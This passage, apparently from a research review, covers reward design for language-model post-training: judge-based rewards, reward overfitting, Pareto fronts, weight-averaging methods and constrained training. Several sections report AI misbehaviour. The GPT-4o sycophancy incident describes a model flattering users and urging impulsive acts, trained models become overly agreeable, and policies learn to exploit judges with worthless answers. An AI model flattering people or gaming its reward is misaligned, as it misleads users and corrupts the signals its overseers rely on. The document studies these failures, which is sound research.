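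Reweighting the same criteria would hardly have exposed the problem. The starting model would have outscored the trained one only if the criteria for correctness and restraint had carried about 88% of the weight. Too few of the rubrics' criteria covered the trained model's new faults, and listing every way an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing what it should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained only one model per setting.

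### Do people agree with the judges?

The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which may share biases with the training judge. Three studies with human judges had different results.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The reward was an unweighted sum of two judge scores, one for similarity to what the person had said and one for completeness. The sum rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before answering. Two people compared the model's lines with the real ones on 100 samples. They preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time, but never preferred the trained model's line, which had become wordy and too eager to agree. The study is small, but chance can't explain a drop of that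 size. The researchers had already discarded two other reward components because the judge and human raters disagreed about them, so checking the judge in advance didn't prevent the failure.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had the opposite experience in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where they trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. Each goal had its own rubric, drawn from a published paper, and the experts approved 84% of the rubrics' criteria. The researchers also penalized plans above a length limit, because early runs had produced much longer ones. The goal-specific rubrics and the length penalty probably both helped, though the human comparison didn't test them separately.

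In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four judge models preferred the trained model in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The majority of human raters preferred it in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won similar shares of the human verdicts (85%) and the judges' majority verdicts (83%). The test was small and the raters were not experts, but the results give no sign that the judges preferred the wrong model.

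Developers can thus sometimes manage the risk of sharing a judge, but they can't tell from the judge's score whether they have succeeded, because that score also rose in the failures.

### When the evaluation lacks the measure that matters

An evaluation can also fail because training makes the model worse in a way that none of its scores measure. Adding more questions only makes those scores more precise.

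On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how an update made its model sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

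Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 higher. If the two are combined in a weighted sum, training favors flattery when the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the primary reward's weight. Average scores might still improve, because the thumbs signal could be useful on most other questions.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the deployment evaluations tracked it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and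 later called that the wrong decision.

The questions in the A/B test were as fresh as possible because real users typed them. But the company's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not it has become sycophantic. The test also lacked the one measure that could have exposed the problem.

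The cause is less certain than the gap in testing. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes "may have played a part", including better use of memory and fresher data, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights or describes a training run with one of the changes removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lower weight on the thumbs signal would have prevented the problem, or whether OpenAI reduced the weight of the primary signal rather than just diluting it by adding another.

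OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good. The new evaluations cover a failure it now knows about. Letting concerns block a release is probably more useful for catching unknown failures, because the testers had noticed something that did not show up in any score.

### When a reward fits only one training setup

A reward can also overfit to the algorithm and settings with which a developer tested it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They call the combination of algorithm, settings and task a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

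M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

One choice of reward weights can train a policy that does the real task better than an alternative would in the context where the developer tried them, but worse on average across a wider range of contexts. New test questions can't reveal this failure because it appears only when somebody trains another model with those reward weights.

Booth and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its performance is the number of steps it spends not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked many such rewards by the agents' performance and compared the rankings across contexts using rank correlation, where 1 means the same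 order and 0 means unrelated orders.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (three pairs) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate (one pair) | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

At a correlation of 0.12, the better of two rewards in one context is also better in another about 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

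Two features of the experiment probably lower these correlations. First, the researchers varied the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.5. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at 0.99 but 0.1% at 0.5, a much larger change than most developers would make. Second, each score averages only ten agents, so it depends partly on luck. For example, one reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

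They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the same task. Of these, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the task. Most participants had based the reward on how good each state was and forgotten that rewards add up over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns a positive reward, an agent can collect a high total by standing at the water forever. A language model usually gets one reward per response, but a term that rewards every additional claim can cause a similar problem.

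The study also found overfitting in 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. It counted participants as overfitting if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final one by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each, that is 4 steps per episode. This criterion is loose, so the 53% figure is more reliable.

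### Evidence from language models

For language models, there is good evidence that the same reward can work differently in different setups. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if the scores rank those responses perfectly. Because policies write different responses, a reward model that works well for training one policy can train another very slowly. The proof of this second result applies to a simplified kind of policy, and experiments in the paper with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

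In a weighted sum, such differences change the balance between the components. Suppose precision has a weight of 1, and the judge's verdict has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.10 across one model's responses, it has twice the influence of the verdict. If its standard deviation is only 0.02 for another model, it has less than half the verdict's influence. Weights tuned on the first model would therefore produce a different trade-off on the second.

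In a more extreme case described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training with random rewards improved a Qwen model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar difference between models when training rewarded incorrect answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), even two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model improved by different amounts after training on identical responses with identical random rewards.

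A developer who tried a new reward component only on Qwen could therefore credit it with a gain that a meaningless reward would also have produced. New questions would help catch this mistake, because the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen much of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But new questions would not show whether the component works on other models.

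Results can also depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Liang and colleagues compared sums with products and found that the better way of combining scores can also depend on the model.

These results make it likely that good reward weights are partly specific to a setup, but they don't show how specific. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the gridworld comparison with language models, training several of them with the same set of weightings and comparing how the weightings rank for each model.

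### Wrong weights in more capable models

A wrong relative weight between two objectives does no harm until the model can increase its reward by sacrificing one for the other. For example, a model that knows few facts can't gain much from a reward that gives too much weight to detail. In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied flawed rewards, including some that gave the right objectives the wrong weights. They found that as agents became more capable, their behavior could change abruptly, with the reward still rising while true performance fell sharply.

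Later work on language models supports the view that capability matters. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a policy can't exploit a reward's errors if it is too weak to produce the responses that trigger them. In one study it reviews, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted exploiting the reward even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size exploited it.

There is less support for a sudden change with size. Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen model on rubrics without their remedy. The table gives the stronger judge's best score for each model, followed by its average score over steps 400 to 600:

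| Parameters | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 → 16.3 | 50.3 → 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 → 23.2 | 63.2 → 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 → 28.2 | 67.5 → 50.4 |

All three got worse, and the middle one lost the most. A little of each drop is selection inflation, because the best score is the highest of about thirty. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weaker judge, the share of new credits that the stronger models rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every size. Both studies used only Qwen models, and the largest was far smaller than a leading commercial model, so there could be a threshold outside the range of sizes tested.

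Sudden changes can also occur within a training run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly once the models had learned to produce worthless answers that this judge rated highly. In one case, the judge of a public benchmark also rated such answers highly.

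Developers often save compute by comparing weights on a small model or in short runs, but these comparisons can miss this kind of failure completely. If Yang and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen almost none of the decline.

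## Pareto methods

Developers can train many models, discard any that another model beats on every objective, and choose from the rest, rather than fixing the weights in advance. The remaining models' scores, called the Pareto front, show which trade-offs are possible. For language models, two arguments for using a front are weaker than they look. The first, made by some researchers, is that a fixed weighted sum can't reach some of the best trade-offs. The second is that a front is safer from overfitting than a single choice of weights.

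### Dominance and supported points

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it.

Chen and colleagues compared five reward weightings. Their main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) beat the starting model on precision, supported claims and win rate, so it dominates it. None of the five trained models dominates another, so all five are Pareto-optimal. For instance, the model with λ = 0.01 and no judge has the highest precision but the lowest win rate.

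All five models survive, but this means little. If they were equally good and the errors in their three scores were all independent, an average of 3.3 would still look Pareto-optimal, because a model that is lucky on any one score is hard to dominate.

A point on the front is supported if some weighted sum of the objectives would select it. Two of the five models fail this test. Suppose a developer keeps two models and sends each prompt to one of them at random. The average scores of this mix lie between those of its two parts:

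| Model or mix | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 75% of prompts to λ = 0, 25% to λ = 0.1 (both μ = 0.1) | 67.8% | 32.8 | 52.2% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Half to λ = 0.01, μ = 0 and half to λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 71.3% | 33.7 | 45.7% |

The 75–25 mix matches the model with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 on supported claims and beats it on the other two scores. For any weights on the three scores, the mix's weighted sum is an average of its two parts' weighted sums, so at least one part beats the λ = 0.01 model. A developer who picks the model with the highest weighted sum would therefore never choose the λ = 0.01 model.

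The differences are too small to prove that the model is unsupported. The average win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the standard deviation of precision across responses is 20 points, average precision has a standard error of about 0.5. Gaps of 0.4 and 0.7 points could easily come from the choice of questions. The model trained for precision alone falls short by more, but each weighting had only one training run, so chance variation in training could account for much of that.

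### Can a weighted sum miss part of the front?

Lu and colleagues, who adjusted reward weights during training, write that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". Their premises are that weighted sums select only supported points and that the front also contains unsupported ones.

Maximizing a weighted sum of objectives finds only the supported points on a Pareto front. On a plot of precision against win rate, models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum moves the line outward to the last attainable point. If the front has a dent, the line touches the points on either side but never reaches the bottom of the dent.

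But the front has no dents if the policy may choose responses at random and each objective is an average over responses. The score on objective i is then

Jᵢ(π) = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x) · rᵢ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. Take any two policies, π and π′. A policy that follows π with probability α and π′ otherwise is also a valid policy, and because the formula is linear in the probabilities, its score is

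α · Jᵢ(π) + (1 − α) · Jᵢ(π′)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the scores move along a straight line from one policy to the other. The set of attainable scores therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can touch a convex set at any boundary point without cutting through it. At a Pareto-optimal point, the slope of that surface gives nonnegative weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

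*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves the same result for agents that take a sequence of actions, choosing each with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This case is harder because averaging two such agents' action probabilities doesn't average their scores in the same proportion, so the short argument above is not enough. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that for tasks of fixed length, the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Weighted sums with all positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal policies.

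*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the same geometry to compute whole fronts. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), with K objectives, mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough to reach any trade-off on the front. A deterministic policy always acts the same way in the same situation. Precision, detail and helpfulness would therefore require mixing at most three such policies.

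Lu, Herman and Yu list two works among those behind a belief, more than a decade old, that the attainable set is irregularly shaped, but both works make slightly different points. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that if a user's preferences are a weighted sum, only the supported policies are worth considering. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that a weighted sum can't always express what users prefer. Neither point implies that the front has dents when policies can be random.

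The experiments with dynamic weights don't show dents either. With the REINFORCE algorithm, dynamic weighting averaged 80.2% accuracy, 1,202 tokens per response and a clarity score of 0.87 over the checkpoints on its front. The best averages from three fixed weightings were 76.4%, 1,336 tokens and 0.85, and Lu and colleagues report that their front dominates the fixed-weight ones. But no attainable model can dominate one that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights, because the dominating model would have a larger sum. The fixed-weight runs must therefore have stopped short of their own maximum. Changing the weights probably helped by making training more efficient.

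### Where the convexity argument fails

Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies are deterministic, meaning that the model always gives the same response to a given prompt. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for precision and helpfulness. No other single response dominates the balanced one, but a deterministic model can't learn it from any weighted sum. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced response always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while one of the other two always has at least 0.5. The problem shrinks with thousands of prompts, because even a deterministic model can favor precision on some and helpfulness on others.

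If the model may answer at random, giving each of the two extreme responses half the time yields an average score of 0.5 on both objectives, which dominates the balanced response. But each person still gets an answer that is either useless or false. A developer who wants every answer to be reasonably good on both objectives has a goal that is non-linear in the scores of each response, such as their product, which is 0.16 for the balanced response and zero for the extreme ones. The developer can compute this product for each response and use it as the reward, which is then averaged over responses like any other objective. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, studied such goals for tasks with many steps, where the policy also has to depend on the reward collected so far.

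Even where a weighted sum can reach every point in theory, the weights may be poor controls. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.2, 0.8), another scores (0.8, 0.2), and choosing randomly between them can give any point on the line between those scores. The best policy always takes the action that scores 0.8 on whichever objective has more weight. With equal weights, every point on the line ties, so no weights single out (0.5, 0.5).

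Tchebycheff scalarization avoids this by minimizing the largest weighted shortfall,

max over i of λᵢ · (best possible score on objective i − actual score)

The full version adds a small constant to each shortfall. The λᵢ are preference weights that sum to 1. In the example, equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give (0.6, 0.4). Each point on the line has its own weights, so a developer can move along the line gradually by changing them.

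Lu, Herman and Yu keep the weighted sum and add a strictly concave term that rewards randomness, so that each set of weights has a single best policy. For language models, the usual penalty on drift from the starting model has a similar effect. A small change in the weights then changes the best policy only slightly, but the penalty also keeps the model from reaching the outermost scores.

Another limit of real networks is that a single network may be unable to reproduce a mix of two others, although a developer can still run both and choose between them at random. Training may also stop where no small adjustment helps. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore aim for Pareto-stationary policies, which no small adjustment can improve on every objective at once.

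A Pareto front drawn after a short training run can show a conflict between objectives that longer training would partly remove. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a 400-step rerun of Chen and colleagues' method on a reduced budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on AlpacaFact, about a tenth of the published gains. Supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on AlpacaFact. The rerun thus traded detail for precision, whereas the published model dominates its starting point.

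### How developers produce a front

The most direct method is to train one model for each set of weights and discard the dominated models. Lu and colleagues also kept checkpoints saved during each run, which adds points without extra training. With GRPO, the points on their fixed-weight fronts took 71.5 steps on average to reach, compared with 62.6 for the method that changes the weights. They found little benefit with two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues started from the same Llama model.

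A full grid is expensive. Three weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1 can take 66 combinations, and each needs its own reinforcement learning run. Other methods reduce the cost:

| Method | Training for 66 weightings of three objectives |
|---|---|
| One run per weighting | 66 reinforcement learning runs |
| Multi-objective DPO | 66 cheaper runs on fixed data |
| Rewarded soups | 3 reinforcement learning runs |
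| Model conditioned on scores or weights | 1 run |

**Multi-objective DPO.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred by people over the other, without using a separate reward model or generating new responses. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several objectives. Suppose people chose y⁺ over y⁻ as the more helpful response, and a reward model scores safety. Helpfulness has weight w and safety 1 − w.

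With the penalty on drift, the best policy for any reward satisfies

reward(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

That last term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Write Δ for the difference between the log ratios of y⁺ and y⁻, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards y⁺. The difference in the weighted reward is then βΔ. Subtracting the part due to safety and dividing by w leaves the difference in helpfulness:

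d = (βΔ − (1 − w) · (safety of y⁺ − safety of y⁻)) / w

The standard model of human choice says that people prefer y⁺ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability.

If the more helpful response, y⁺, is also less safe, the formula makes training push the model towards it less strongly. Suppose w = 0.5 and y⁺ scores 2 points lower for safety. At the start of training, Δ is zero and d is 2, so the model already assigns people's choice a probability of 88%. Training therefore pushes the model towards y⁺ only about a quarter as hard as it would if the two responses were equally safe.

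Zhou and colleagues tested this on 10,000 examples from a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long-form question answering. The resulting Pareto fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, and producing them used about a third of the compute. The two methods have the same optimal policies in theory, but their results can differ in practice, at least with one objective. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary DPO to improve precision, the model reached 67.8% precision, 25.7 supported claims and a win rate of 37.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning for precision alone did better on all three measures.

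**Rewarded soups.** This method, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from one model and trains a separate copy for each objective. The developer then averages the copies' parameters:

θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ

The coefficients sum to 1 and usually equal the desired weights. A new weighting needs only a new average, which takes little compute. But the averaged network can score above or below the line between the two models' scores, whereas choosing between the models at random guarantees scores on that line.

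Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which averaging does badly. A "model" has just two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), but the best model with equal weights is (2, −0.6). The average scores −2 on r₁ and −5 on r₂. It isn't Pareto-optimal, because the model at (1.6, −0.26) scores higher on both rewards, with about −1.96 on r₁ and −4.13 on r₂.

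Xie and colleagues instead train each copy on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one copy is trained with weights of 0.6 on r₁ and 0.4 on r₂, and the other with the reverse. Their average is about (2, −0.58), close to the best model. To serve other preferences, the method solves for the coefficients that reproduce the desired weights. A user who cares only about r₁ would need coefficients of 3 and −2, which lie far outside the range between the two trained copies. The mixture also has to be tuned, which Xie and colleagues do by comparing shorter training runs.

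Ghari and colleagues average the copies every m steps and continue training each from the average. With m = 1, this amounts to training on the weighted sum, while averaging only once, at the end, gives a rewarded soup. Their analysis of how fast the method converges assumes simple convex losses, which real networks don't have. They caution that faster convergence in training can increase overfitting, and recommend checking performance on a validation set.

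**Conditioned models.** A single model can also cover many trade-offs if the prompt specifies which one to aim for. In a version that Ghari and colleagues describe, developers score existing responses on every objective, add those scores to the prompts, and train the model to reproduce each response. A user can then ask, for example, for a response with high precision and moderate detail. Users can also request combinations of scores that the model can't achieve, so developers still have to measure what each request produces.

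Methods that need few training runs make it easier to overfit. A soup of three models yields 66 candidates from only three training runs, and a developer who picks the one with the best benchmark score has tried 66 settings. The winning score could be too high by up to about 2.4 standard errors, though probably by less, because neighboring averages are similar.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

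Researchers often compare two fronts by their hypervolume, the size of the region each covers. They measure it from a reference point chosen to be worse than every model on every objective. With two objectives, each model covers a rectangle with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the model's scores.

The reference point contains a hidden preference. Take two of the factuality models, the main one (68.1% precision, 54.4% win rate) and the one with λ = 0.01 and no judge (74.5% and 36.9%):

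| Reference point (precision, win rate) | Main model | λ = 0.01, no judge |
|---|---|---|
| (45, 35) | 448 | 56 |
| (65, 0) | 169 | 351 |

For a single model, the hypervolume is the product of its margins over the reference point on the two objectives, so the choice of reference point determines how much a gain in one objective counts relative to a gain in the other. With a reference of (45, 35), the main model's margins are 23.1 points in precision and 19.4 in win rate, and a small gain in precision increases the hypervolume as much as a gain in win rate about 0.8 times as large. With a reference of (65, 0), the equivalent gain in win rate is about 17.5 times as large.

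One advantage of hypervolume over a weighted sum is that rescaling an objective doesn't change how fronts rank. For example, scoring precision from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every front's hypervolume by the same factor. But a developer who picks the reference point after seeing the scores can still change which front has the largest hypervolume.

### Fronts on validation and test data

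*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can be Pareto-optimal on validation data and dominated on test data. Scoring all the models on the test set and keeping only those that are Pareto-optimal there would bias the evaluation in two ways. It would overstate what a user would get, because a user choosing from the validation front might have picked a model that was eliminated on the test set. It would also give an unfair advantage to a method that returns as many models as possible, because the selection would happen on the test set.

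Their protocol has four steps:

1. Search for settings on the validation set and keep the models that are Pareto-optimal there.
2. Score only those models on the test set.
3. Form an optimistic front from the models that no other kept model dominates on the test set, and a pessimistic front from those that dominate no other.
4. Compute the hypervolume of both. The difference is the approximation gap, which is zero if the whole set is still Pareto-optimal.

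One method beats another only if its pessimistic hypervolume is larger than the other's optimistic one.

Feurer and colleagues tried the protocol on a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, with 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They tuned two kinds of classifier by random search, with precision and recall as the objectives. (Precision here is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.) The table gives hypervolumes, and the test columns run from pessimistic to optimistic:

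| Settings tried | Random forest, validation | Random forest, test | Linear model, validation | Linear model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

A Pareto front can overfit in the same way as a single score. For the linear model, trying ten times as many settings raised the validation hypervolume from 0.580 to 0.634, but both test figures fell. For the random forest, going from 200 settings to 500 raised the optimistic test figure and lowered the pessimistic one, so a user's result depended more on which model they picked.

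Feurer and colleagues conclude that the linear model was better after 50 settings and the random forest was better after 200, but they reach no verdict at 100 or 500. By their own rule, the random forest was also better after 100 settings, because its pessimistic value in the table (0.597) exceeds the linear model's optimistic value (0.580).

They chose a small dataset because it makes scores vary a lot, and they used a single split, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models. The six factuality benchmarks have 1,768 questions, and most of the differences that keep the five models on the front are fairly large. The main model's place on the front is among the less secure. It leads the model with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 by 1.0 point of precision and 2.6 points of win rate, but trails it on supported claims. If new questions reversed both leads, the λ = 0.01 model would dominate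 it.

### Trade-offs that exist only in the data

In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) bound how far a measured Pareto front can fall short of the true one, which a developer would see with unlimited data. Suppose that, with high probability, all models' measured scores on each objective i are within Cᵢ of their true scores. Then for every truly Pareto-optimal model, the measured front contains a model that is at most 2Cᵢ worse on each objective. A developer who measures the front with enough data therefore won't miss a good trade-off by much.

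But a model on the measured front can be far from every truly Pareto-optimal one. To prove this, Súkeník and Lampert use a classifier that has to predict the result of a fair coin toss from an unrelated number between 0 and 1. The classifier splits this range into segments and makes one prediction for each. The objectives are to minimize the number of segments and the number of errors. No classifier can do better than 50% on new tosses, so the only truly Pareto-optimal ones make the same prediction everywhere. On a finite set of tosses, though, extra segments let a classifier fit the results more closely, so accuracy on the measured front rises with the number of segments.

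Súkeník and Lampert prove that the reverse does hold under an extra condition, called ray completeness. When objectives are expressed as losses, every straight line from zero into the region of positive losses must meet the true front. They don't expect most real problems to meet this condition. It fails if even the best possible model has some minimum error on one objective, as a factual model surely does.

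The paper's guarantee for weighted sums holds for all weights at once, so trying more weights doesn't weaken it. This is possible only because the margins Cᵢ already cover every model that training could produce, and for a network with billions of parameters, such margins would usually be too wide to be useful. If the guarantee has to cover only five finished models, with two scores between 0 and 1 on 1,768 equally weighted questions, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 4 points at 95% confidence. The loss of up to 2Cᵢ is then about 8 points, nearly half the range of win rates among the five models.

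### Choosing a point on the front

A Pareto front removes only models that another model matches on every objective and beats on at least one. In the factuality case, it removed the starting model and left all five trained ones. Feurer and colleagues found that researchers who tune for several objectives usually pick the final model with a weighted sum, a single score or a rule of thumb. With a weighted sum, the developer still has to choose the exchange rate between objectives that the front was meant to postpone, and now does so after seeing the scores. The developer can instead choose a model by setting a limit on one objective, but someone has to decide what that limit should be.

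Some developers let users choose the trade-off between objectives. Zhou and colleagues want different groups to have models that suit their values, and Xie and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which let people choose between accurate, balanced and creative modes. If users choose by what they need, the benchmark doesn't influence their choice. The developer still decides which models to offer and which one is the default.

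## Constrained training in place of fixed weights

In constrained training, the developer picks one objective to maximize and sets a minimum for each of the others. Training then finds the weights that meet those minimums, so the developer doesn't have to choose them.

### The constrained problem

Write J₀(π) for the average score of policy π on the main objective, and J₁(π) to Jₖ(π) for its averages on the others. The problem is to

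maximize J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ c₁, …, Jₖ(π) ≥ cₖ

where c₁ to cₖ are the thresholds. A maximum, such as a cap on harmful responses, fits the same form with the signs reversed. For factual answers, a developer might maximize precision while keeping the win rate against the starting model at 50% or more.

The usual method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a number mᵢ that is never negative, and combines everything in one formula, the Lagrangian:

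L(π, m) = J₀(π) + m₁ · (J₁(π) − c₁) + … + mₖ · (Jₖ(π) − cₖ)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. The thresholds don't depend on the policy, so the policy trains on the weighted sum R₀ + m₁R₁ + … + mₖRₖ, with the multipliers as weights.

### How a multiplier changes during training

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a simple version for GRPO. Every multiplier starts at zero, and after each batch of responses the program updates it:

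mᵢ ← max(0, mᵢ + η · (cᵢ − batch average of Rᵢ))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Suppose the developer maximizes precision with a minimum win rate of 50%, and η is 2. With invented win rates, three updates look like this:

| Update | Win rate in the batch | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2 × 0.06 = +0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 47% | 2 × 0.03 = +0.06 | 0.18 |
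| 3 | 52% | 2 × −0.02 = −0.04 | 0.14 |

After the first update, winning the judge's vote adds as much reward as 12 points of precision. The win rate is still too low in the second batch, so the vote's value rises to 18 points. In the third batch the win rate is above the required 50%, and the value drops to 14. If the win rate stayed above 50% without any reward for winning, the multiplier would fall to zero and training would optimize precision alone. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a real run, where the multiplier rose while the model exceeded a limit on harmfulness and fell once the model was back under it.

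If the multiplier settles, its final value is the amount of precision given up for the last point of win rate. In theory, a developer could usually get the same model by using that value as a fixed weight from the start, except where the Pareto front is straight. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2). No fixed weights make an even mix of the two the only best choice, but requiring at least 0.5 on the second objective does.

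### Safe RLHF

Two groups applied constraints to language models in October 2023. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that was as helpful as possible without being harmful. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each one as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, using the safety labels to set the cost to zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe.

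They first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. The multiplier follows

ln m ← ln m + α · m · (average cost − threshold)

so it grows or shrinks by a percentage and never reaches zero.

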